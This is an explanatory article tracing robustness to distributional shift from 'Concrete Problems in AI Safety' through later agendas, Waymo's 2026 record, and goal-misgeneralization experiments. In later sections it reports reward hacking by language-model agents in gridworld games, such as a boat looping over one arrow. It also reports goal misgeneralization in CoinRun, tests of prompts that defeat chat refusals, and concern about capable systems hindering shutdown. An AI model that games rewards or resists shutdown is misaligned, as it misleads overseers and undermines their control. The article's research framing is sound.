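# Robustness to distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later research agendas

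## Distributional shift as an accident risk in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples, such as recordings of speech, photographs, or the rooms in which a robot practised, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The situations a system learns from, and how often each occurs, make up its training distribution. In use, the system may encounter situations that were missing from training, or familiar ones in very different proportions. Researchers call this difference distributional shift, and they call an input unlike those in training out-of-distribution. A system is robust to distributional shift if it still behaves acceptably when the shift occurs.

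Statisticians studied distributional shift long before it became a topic in AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, made it one of five research problems about accidents. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system, which excludes deliberate misuse of a system against other people. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines, which they thought led to needlessly speculative discussion, and chose problems on which people could start running experiments. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

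### A robot that changes workplace

The running example in the paper is an imaginary cleaning robot. Suppose it learned its trade on factory floors, where harsh chemicals worked well. Its owner then moves it to an office. The chemicals may do a lot of damage there, and if somebody has brought a dog to work, the robot, which has never come across a pet, may try to wash it with soap. No part has broken, and the robot is doing what worked before. (Amodei and colleagues also run the example the other way, from office to factory. Nothing in the argument depends on the direction.)

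"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases, or hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. Second, the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The robot should throw out only what nobody wants, but it can't ask about every object, so it extrapolates from a few answers and sometimes gets it wrong. Third, the objective may be right but the learning process causes harm, because there is too little data, the data is badly chosen, or the model is too simple for the task. Distributional shift belongs to this third category, along with the dangers of a robot experimenting while it learns.

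"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies distributional shift by asking whether the harm would disappear if the system had perfect beliefs about the world. A robot that knew everything about vases would still knock one over if its objective gave vases no weight. But a robot whose objective was a clean, undamaged office would not use chemicals it knew would damage the furniture. The paper therefore treats distributional shift as a problem of mistaken belief and assumes that the objective is correct. Later researchers questioned that assumption after finding systems that were trained on a correct objective but still learned the wrong goal.

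### Performing well, and knowing when not

Amodei and colleagues write p₀ for the distribution a model is trained on and p∗ for the one it encounters in use. They expect developers to have plenty of labelled data (inputs paired with the right answer) from p₀, but little or none from p∗. The shortage of labels from p∗ makes the problem hard, because with a thousand labelled examples from the office, a developer could count the robot's mistakes there or retrain it.

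*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sets two goals for a model facing distributional shift. The model should often perform well on the test distribution p∗, and its stated confidence should drop when its error rate rises, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) describes the same two goals more plainly, asking for systems that are robust to the change or at least fail gracefully. A model can meet either goal without meeting the other, and the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* later put them in separate research areas.

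Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent errors, where a model is wrong but confident, because of what can happen after the mistake. Most ordinary safeguards depend on some sign of doubt, which is missing in these cases. A medical classifier with low confidence in a diagnosis can pass the case to a doctor, but a confident misdiagnosis gives nobody a reason to check. A system that runs a power grid might wrongly infer that a region is short of electricity and overload the grid by sending more. Designers also build safety checks out of learned components, such as a vision system that confirms a route is clear, and these checks can fail without warning in an unfamiliar scene.

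Amodei described a real case of distributional shift in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Concrete Problems In AI Safety With Dario Amodei And Seth Baum*. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas, which Amodei attributed partly to training data made up largely of white people. He thought a system may not always be able to respond well to something wholly new, but it should be able to recognise that it is new and take care over how to label it.

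### Reweighting the training data

The first remedy Amodei and colleagues discuss assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Formally, p₀(y|x) = p∗(y|x), where x is the input and y is the answer. Under this assumption, a developer can use importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to the statistician Shimodaira's 2000 work. This method weights each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x), which is how many times more common that kind of input is in use than in training.

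Take a robot whose training consisted of 90% office jobs and 10% factory jobs, and which now does the reverse. It botches 2% of office jobs and 30% of factory jobs. Its average error in training is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%,

and its average error in use is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%.

The robot has got no worse at either kind of job, yet it now fails almost six times as often. Importance weighting recovers the higher figure from the training data alone. Office jobs get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and factory jobs a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the weighted error is

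0.9 × 1/9 × 2% + 0.1 × 9 × 30% = 27.2%.

The developer needs to know how common each kind of job is in the new workplace, but doesn't need labels from it. The developer can also use the same weights to retrain the robot, so that mistakes in factories count for more.

If factories become rarer in training but still make up 90% of use, the factory weight, which is 0.9 divided by their share of the training data, rises quickly. The last column below gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally reliable estimate.

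| Factory share of training | Weight of a factory job | Factory jobs among 1,000 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 100 | about 123 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | about 12 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 1 | about 1 |
| 0% | undefined | 0 | none |

With a share of 0.1%, the estimate depends almost entirely on one factory job. The robot's estimated error is near 0.2% if it did that job well and near 90% if it botched it, while the true error is still 27.2%. With no factory jobs, there is nothing to weight, however many office jobs the developer adds. More generally, Amodei and colleagues stated that the variance of the estimate is very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p∗ are close together. The robot that has never seen a pet belongs in the bottom row of the table, so the method fails in the kind of case that prompted the worry.

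The problem is worse for systems that act over many steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys it for whole sequences of events, where the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the steps are independent and alike, the average squared weight of the sequence, which governs the variance, is also the product of the averages for each step. An average of 1.1 per step, which reflects a slight mismatch, grows to about 13,800 over a hundred steps.

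### An assumption that nobody can check

A developer can see that factory jobs are rare in the training data, but checking whether the right answer to each input has stayed the same would require labels from the new workplace, which the developer doesn't have. Amodei and colleagues called covariate shift a very strong and untestable assumption. They found the untestability especially troubling for safety because it can lead to silent failures. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) give a simple example in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. A model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and then the two labels are swapped. The images themselves stay the same, so no number of unlabelled images will reveal the change.

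This problem extends beyond contrived cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without some assumption about the kind of shift, a classifier's accuracy in the new setting cannot be determined, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs. The paper's example contrasts covariate shift with label shift, in which the frequency of each answer changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same.

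Suppose that half the puddles in the cleaning robot's training data are oil and half are water. 90% of the oil puddles and 40% of the water puddles look shiny. The robot treats every shiny puddle as oil and every other puddle as water, so it is wrong 25% of the time. In the new workplace, the share of shiny puddles falls from 65% to 45%. If covariate shift holds, a puddle of either appearance is as likely to be oil as before, and the robot's error rate falls to about 22%. But the share of shiny puddles would also fall to 45% if only one puddle in ten were now oil, while oil and water each looked the same as before. The error rate would then rise to 37%. The camera records the same share of shiny puddles in both cases, so that share can't be used to determine whether the robot has improved slightly or become much worse.

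Amodei and colleagues thought that assumptions like label shift are usually easier to test. For example, if only 30% of the puddles looked shiny, no mixture of the old oil and the old water could produce that share, so label shift would be ruled out. However, the developer must now model what each kind of puddle looks like, and such methods can do very badly when that model is wrong.

### Remedies that assume less

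Developers could instead choose a family of models broad enough to contain the truth, so that a single model is best on both the training and test distributions. Amodei and colleagues doubted that developers can rely on this, because nature is often more complicated than the family they pick. Even a family of all possible computer programs would not fully solve the problem, because a finite amount of data can only single out programs up to a certain length.

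That led them to partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. In their example, y is a linear function of x plus noise, and the modeller assumes only that the noise averages zero at every x. This is enough to recover the function, which then gives the smallest squared error however the distribution of x changes. Econometricians have many methods of this kind, but machine learning researchers had made little use of them by 2016. Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether such models would always be limited to simple situations or very cautious predictions.

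A more modest goal is to estimate a model's error rate on the new distribution without labels and without trying to reduce it. Steinhardt and Liang do this for inputs with three parts that are independent of one another given the correct label. When the predictions from all three parts agree, they are probably correct, and when they disagree, the model is probably failing. The error rate can be calculated from the pattern of agreement, even if the new inputs look nothing like the old ones. The method can therefore at least show that a model's error is large when good predictions are not possible. However, it requires the parts to remain independent given the label in the new distribution, and it cannot detect swapped labels either.

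Later work has made such estimates more practical, but they still require assumptions. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. They then use the share of new examples above the threshold to estimate accuracy on the new data. In their experiments this predicted accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods, though they also prove that it must fail on some shifts. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) lets the learner reject the task, but only if it detects a shift. Otherwise the learner must return a classifier with a guarantee about its error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to neural networks. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues wanted, but the guarantee is of little use unless some single classifier does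 well on both the familiar and the new data.

Engineers often take a blunter approach: they train a model on many different distributions and hope it will cope with a new one. One member of the 2016 group had seen this work in speech recognition. Success on a new distribution wasn't guaranteed, however, so Amodei and colleagues asked for stress tests on data substantially different from anything in training, and for a way to recognise inputs too novel for a good prediction. The strongest later evidence comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's researchers compared it with a model trained on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read speech. The two did almost equally well on LibriSpeech, but Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average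 on other datasets. This is a large gain, although some of it may come from Whisper having already been trained on similar recordings. If so, its broad training made the shift smaller, and how it copes with a large shift remains an open question.

Once a system detects an unfamiliar input, it needs a way to respond. It can ask a person, but when its output is complicated, such as a whole transcript, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time. It can also fall back on a cautious policy that keeps it within reach of safe states. Engineers had methods for constructing such policies, but Amodei and colleagues knew of nobody who had combined them with a detector of unfamiliar inputs. An agent that can act has further options. For example, a robot that cannot make out an instruction can move closer to the speaker. Amodei and colleagues regarded this approach as mostly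 unexplored, perhaps because researchers trained agents in simulated worlds too simple to require it.

### The speech experiment

Amodei and colleagues based their proposed test on their own experience with speech recognisers. Those trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes. The challenge was to train a state-of-the-art system on one standard dataset (they cited a corpus of Wall Street Journal text read aloud) so that it is well calibrated on noisy and accented speech. The system may transcribe this speech poorly, but its confidence must match its accuracy, and its performance on the original data must not suffer. As an extension, they suggested an agent that interprets speech as part of a larger task and acts sensibly on its own estimate of how well it heard.

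Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, ran a similar test on Whisper. They added speech-like noise to 400 sentences at 29 volume levels. Accuracy began to fall quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but calibration remained good until the noise was 5 to 10 decibels louder. In the loudest conditions, 11.1% of tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Adding a small network that identifies suspect tokens and lowers their confidence reduced this to 6.6%.

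Broad training also improved calibration up to a point, beyond which the silent errors returned. The repair is less general than the 2016 challenge requires, because Huo and colleagues trained it on the same kind of noise they tested it on. They also excluded passages that Whisper had obviously made up. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) studied such passages in recordings of company earnings calls. All seven of the modern recognisers it examined invented text, sometimes in transcripts that were otherwise almost correct. Speech systems still cannot reliably detect their own errors. State-of-the-art detectors scored only 53.1%, where 100% means catching every invention with no false alarms.

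### Accidents that begin in the organisation

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, used real accidents to re-examine the 2016 taxonomy and found it too narrow. The taxonomy sorts failures by what went wrong in the technical design, but they argue that real accidents often stem from engineering practice and from how organisations test, supervise and deploy their systems. The 2016 definition of an accident covers implementation errors, but none of the five problems is about them.

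Their clearest case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software did not identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board nevertheless attributed the crash to the company's inadequate safety culture. The operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behavior, though they could have. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the Board's findings included the driver's over-reliance on the automation.

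Raji and Dobbe re-examined safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight but not distributional shift, so their criticism has to be adapted to apply to it. The Tempe and Florida crashes both look like shift if such scenes were rare in the training data. On that reading, they count most heavily against the remedy of handing control to a human. Amodei and colleagues had worried about what to ask the human and whether there would be time, but in both crashes the people who were there to step in were not ready. Better detection is still worth pursuing, since the Tesla gave no warning, and even a more attentive company would have wanted a car that could detect when its perception was failing. But shift often results from someone's decision, such as moving a factory robot to an office, and that person could first pay for a few hundred labelled examples from the office.

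The covariate shift assumption failed in a third case, IBM's Watson system for recommending cancer treatment. A new drug led doctors to revise the guidelines for lung cancer, so the right treatment for some patients changed even though the patients did not. The drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, and Watson did not change its recommendations based on those four cases. Unlabelled patient records could not have revealed the problem, which doctors knew about because they had read the new guidelines.

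## Robustness as a research area in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021)

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is a successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt helped write both. It sorts a longer list of problems into four areas. Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand unusual events and attacks. Monitoring helps people notice hazards, including a system's own mistakes and hidden abilities. Alignment means giving systems objectives that represent human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Systemic safety uses machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks or bad decisions by the institutions that control it.

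The paper illustrates this division with the example of a wet floor. The risk depends on how common wet floors are, how many people walk on them, and how badly a fall hurts. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor, monitoring is like a warning sign, and robustness is like being young, since a young adult who falls is less likely to break a hip. Alignment, which makes the system itself less hazardous, has no counterpart in the example.

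Hendrycks and colleagues focused on cases where more capable systems might be less safe, or where the problem looked likely to get harder during the 2020s. They thought robustness qualified and divided it into robustness to rare, extreme events and robustness to adversaries.

### Stop signs and the long tail

Even stop signs can be hard for a driverless car to handle. A sign may be tilted, half hidden behind a tree, or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes the car should ignore the sign, for instance when it is printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each of these cases is rare, but there are many of them, and a mistake can kill someone. Researchers call such events the long tail.

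Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange road scene, and each occurs on average once in a billion miles. A fleet that drives 100 million miles will encounter about 100 such scenes, but it will not have seen about 905 of the 1,000 kinds. After a billion miles, it will still not have seen about 368. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data were still not robust to rare road scenes.

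The paper's other main example is the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to odd movements in the stock market, their reactions fed back into the market, and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. The crash differs from the stop sign example because the trading systems helped create the conditions in which they failed. In the 2016 paper's notation, p∗ (the distribution a system meets in use) depended on the system's own behaviour, so the developers could not have sampled it beforehand.

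Hendrycks and colleagues asked for more than human-level robustness, even though human performance is a natural target for a system that reads X-rays or drives a car. Part of their reason was that people also do badly in the long tail of rare events. Institutions full of experts struggled with the 2008 financial crisis and with COVID-19, and a system that only matched them would fail when they did. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected future systems to work in larger and more connected settings, where feedback loops would produce more extreme events than they do today. Companies have reasons to make a product fairly robust, but little reason to prepare it for something that has never happened.

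The argument is stronger for markets and power grids than for a single car, whose mistakes do limited damage. But the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they all mishandle the same situations, while human drivers do not.

The paper recommends testing systems on "wild" distribution shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than on mild shifts. It also suggests simulated worlds in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs or sudden shocks permanently change the environment. Since nobody can anticipate everything in training, systems should also keep learning after deployment, although attackers could then feed them bad data.

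### Failures that somebody looks for

Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has designed to cause a failure. A malware detector may work well on typical programs and still miss one whose author has studied how to evade it. Average error is a poor measure of this danger. A mistake on one input in a million hardly affects the average, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

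Most research had studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an attacker takes an input x, such as a photograph, and adds a change δ whose size can't exceed a limit ε (‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε). The subscript p indicates how size is measured. When p is infinity, for example, no pixel may change by more than ε. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this version had helped research to progress but warned against concentrating on it too heavily. Malware doesn't have to resemble any harmless program, and someone trying to get a copied image past a copyright filter can rotate it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted defences against visible changes and kinds of attack that the defender has not seen before.

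The adversary can also be another AI system. Developers sometimes train one neural network to score behaviour and a second to earn high scores. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and training rewards the second network for exploiting any errors in it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore regarded adversarial robustness as necessary for alignment as well as for security.

### How the 2021 paper redrew the boundaries

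"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a single problem, distributional shift, to cover both performing well in a new situation and recognizing when a system is failing to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues put performance under robustness and recognition under monitoring, which includes calibration and anomaly detection. They had human operators in mind, and used nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control as models because staff there need to know when to override a machine.

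This makes false alarms a central concern. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real, and operators will soon start ignoring them. Catching more anomalies is therefore of limited use unless the false alarm rate is also very low.

The 2021 paper also widened the subject to include attacks, which made up half of robustness as a research area. The 2016 definition of an accident had excluded deliberate misuse.

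Hendrycks and colleagues also added competent errors, in which an agent skilfully carries out the wrong routine. For example, a digital assistant knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. The paper places these errors under robustness, but its alignment section describes a similar failure, in which systems break an objective into smaller goals and end up pursuing those instead. The two passages share a citation, and the failures could look identical from the outside, since an assistant that books the wrong flight might have either problem. The paper seems to distinguish them by cause. Its conclusion describes an extreme event leading a system with a well-aligned objective to pursue the wrong goal, which makes robustness a condition for staying aligned. Alignment researchers later treated such cases as a separate problem.

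### Driverless cars in 2026

Driving was the paper's main example of a long tail that machine learning had failed to handle for decades. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer. By the same comparison, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

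The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently reached a similar result with older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

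Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco on November 5, 2026. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, having first done so after similar incidents in May. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the state's reason as "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

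Two recalls followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's cars. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one recall concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent this, and federal regulators were investigating.

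These failures closely resemble the examples from 2021. A traffic officer can overrule a sign, and the stop sign on a school bus applies only at certain times. Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that short patches would not make machine learning systems free of errors, and at least two of Waymo's fixes failed.

The two sides of the record are compatible because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways and a few strange scenes barely affect an average crash rate. On city streets, Waymo's cars already have a much lower injury rate than human drivers, so the long tail did not keep them off the road, though in 2021 one might have expected it to. The record is weaker evidence about the extreme events that most worried Hendrycks and colleagues. If some kind of disaster has not happened in 271 million miles, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 90 million miles.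 Even that assumes the system stays the same. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so old miles are an uncertain guide to the present fleet.

### Does robustness come with capability?

Some argue that robustness may not need separate safety research, because developers already want more capable systems. Better driving software, for example, would handle more unusual scenes, and a sufficiently intelligent system should not be fooled by a few altered pixels. Others reply that intelligent people still fall for optical illusions, and that attackers become more capable too.

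In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) considered such arguments a poor guide and measured the relationship instead. Hendrycks, who had proposed the idea, was a co-author. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the model's position along the first principal component, the single weighted combination of test results that best separates the models. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For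 image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, as the capability score.

Results for adversarial robustness depended on the type of test. A static test is a fixed set of difficult or altered inputs, often from attacks on earlier models. A dynamic test searches for inputs that make a model fail.

| Test | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally difficult photographs | static | 97.9% |
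| Language questions chosen to fool earlier models | static | 81.5% |
| Reworded or misspelled language questions (two sets) | static | 65.5% and 45.8% |
| Small computed changes to photographs | dynamic | −41.8% |
| Prompts meant to defeat a chat model's refusals (three sets) | dynamic | −28.4% to −42.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Most of the static tests therefore measured much the same thing as a capability test. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on the dynamic tests. However, the chat tests were only loosely "dynamic", because they reused attacks developed elsewhere, and one consisted of prompts written by people.

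For calibration, the correlation with accuracy depended on the formula. With the Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, Ren and colleagues found correlations of 95.5% for chat models and 98.5% for image classifiers. With root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlations were 20.1% and 15.2%. The results differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the squared gap. For a model that always states the same confidence, this term is its accuracy multiplied by its error rate. In the example below, lower numbers are better.

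| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Squared gap | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.01 | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B gets the better total because it is right more often. A company could therefore improve its model's Brier score without making the model's confidence a better guide to when it is wrong.

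A high correlation across models means that, among the models tested, the more capable ones usually had better safety scores. Capability may not be the cause, since a developer with more money may also do more safety training. The correlation also doesn't measure how safe any model is, because the rankings could match perfectly even if every model failed half the test. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also produce one. With 26 models, a correlation needs to be about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation by the usual standard, and two of the three negative results for chat models are weaker than that. The negative result for photographs comes from 63 classifiers that had all been trained to resist such attacks, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

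The figures also come from models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3, and far stronger models have since replaced them. Ren and colleagues expected these relationships to change as training methods changed.

They concluded that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. By that standard, which resembles the one Hendrycks and colleagues used to choose problems in 2021, static robustness is a weak candidate for separate research and resistance to active attack is a strong one. But people use systems before greater capability has solved every problem, as Waymo's freeway service shows, and somebody has to deal with the remaining failures until then.

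The study also leaves much of the 2016 problem unmeasured. Ren and colleagues tested calibration on standard question sets and photographs, but Hendrycks and colleagues had said that the greater challenge was calibration on data unlike the training data. Ren and colleagues did not test anomaly detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks. The objection is therefore much better supported for accuracy on difficult but recognisable inputs than for silent errors on unfamiliar inputs, which most worried Amodei and colleagues.

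## Losing the ability or losing the goal under distributional shift

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, turned several of the 2016 accident problems into small games. In each, an agent moves one square at a time on a board of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to repeat the actions that earned more.

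Each game has two scores: a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a game a robustness problem if the two scores are the same and a specification problem if they differ. In one specification problem, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The boat can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow. Distributional shift counts as a robustness problem because the reward is correct and the agent only has to keep earning it somewhere new.

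### Moving the lava

In the distributional shift game, the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. It trains on a single map, and in the test the bridge across the lava has moved up or down by one square. Leike and colleagues did not train the agent on many lava maps, the remedy engineers already favoured in 2016, because the test map would then have resembled the training maps. They thought an agent could succeed either by looking for the lava and steering around it, or by keeping as far from the lava as possible in training, which leaves a margin for small changes.

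"AI Safety Gridworlds" trained two kinds of agent that were advanced at the time, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the new map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. A direct route earns about 40 points, and an agent that bumps into a wall until the 100-step limit loses 100, so few runs can have succeeded. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others kept walking into the same wall until time ran out.

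Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same games to four language models as maps of text characters. The prompt told each model which character it was and which moves it could make, but not what to aim for or avoid. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes a success earns 40 points and a failure loses 55, as in the two episodes that Çağatan and Zhao describe step by step.

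| Model | Average score | Estimated successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | about half |
| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | about a fifth |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | about a fifth |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | almost none |

Much stronger models have since replaced all four. The comparison with 2017 is also loose, because Rainbow and A2C were trained on the original map before being tested on an altered version, while the language models had no training on the original.

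Çağatan and Zhao traced one of the failures in detail. GPT-5-mini identified the lava and the goal, and moved along below the lava to get around it. But it miscounted the columns, concluded that it was already under the gap, and moved up into the lava. This was a capability failure, because the system was heading for the right place but lost its competence in the new situation. The other failures may have had different causes.

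### Do robustness problems correct themselves?

Leike and colleagues suggested prioritizing specification problems because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. Training encourages robustness because more robust agents earn more reward, but it gives an agent no reason to correct a faulty reward.

A second experiment by Çağatan and Zhao partly supports this. They used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models on four of the games. The models did very badly in the lava game before training and well afterwards. In the boat game, the two larger models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which gave them about 22 points of reward but a hidden score near zero. Training did not fix every robustness problem. In a game about crossing an island without entering the water, most of the models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode early and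 lost them less reward than wandering around without finding the goal.

The argument also assumes that training continues in the new situation. If developers stop training an agent before they deploy it, the agent can fail repeatedly without learning from the lost reward.

### Two dimensions of robustness

In 2019 Vladimir Mikulik argued that researchers should stop treating robustness as a single quantity, because a system in a new situation may lose its capabilities, or it may keep them and pursue the wrong goal. This idea, known as 2-D robustness, grew out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. Training selects such a system for its good results, so developers can expect it to be competent and to use its abilities as intended in familiar situations, but in new situations either of these can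 fail without the other.

More robust capability helps only if the goal is robust too. Treating robustness as a single quantity misses this, because it implies that more is always better. Suppose a cleaning robot was meant to throw away rubbish but learned to throw away everything on the floor. In the factory where it trained, everything on the floor was rubbish, so nobody noticed the difference. In an office, people leave bags beside their desks. If carpet confuses the robot, it may throw away one bag in ten before it gets stuck. If an engineer fixes the problem with carpet, the robot will throw away all ten. Mikulik himself worried about a system capable enough to hinder people who try to shut it down. He thought that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

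*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) credits a similar distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano called a failure benign if the agent stops behaving capably in a new situation, and malign if it capably pursues an unintended objective. A benign failure can still do serious harm, since a car that fails to brake can kill someone. The argument is that incompetence limits how much damage a system can do, while a system with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent. This is more convincing for a powerful agent than for a simple controller, because a program that runs a power grid could cause a disaster through incompetence alone.

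Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions, and some researchers doubt that goals and capabilities can be cleanly separated. The first experiments therefore used games in which the difference was easy to see.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of an agent that kept its capabilities and pursued the wrong goal. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

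Koch and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level. Reaching the end had been a perfect proxy for collecting the coin in training, and the agent had learned the proxy. Koch and colleagues called this a failure of objective robustness and, in a later version of the paper, goal misgeneralization. They used "goal" to mean a description that helps predict what the agent will do, whether or not the network represents that goal internally.

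A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), illustrates how the score alone can misleadingly suggest partial success. Its trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid hazards.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels where the coin was in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. They counted how often each agent reached the end without the coin, which they classed as a failure of the goal, and how often it died or got stuck, which they classed as a failure of capability. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels, or roughly 2,000 of the 100,000, goal failures fell to about a third of their original frequency, and they fell further as the percentage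 rose. Capability failures became more common, perhaps because an agent that goes after the coin has to reach more awkward places.

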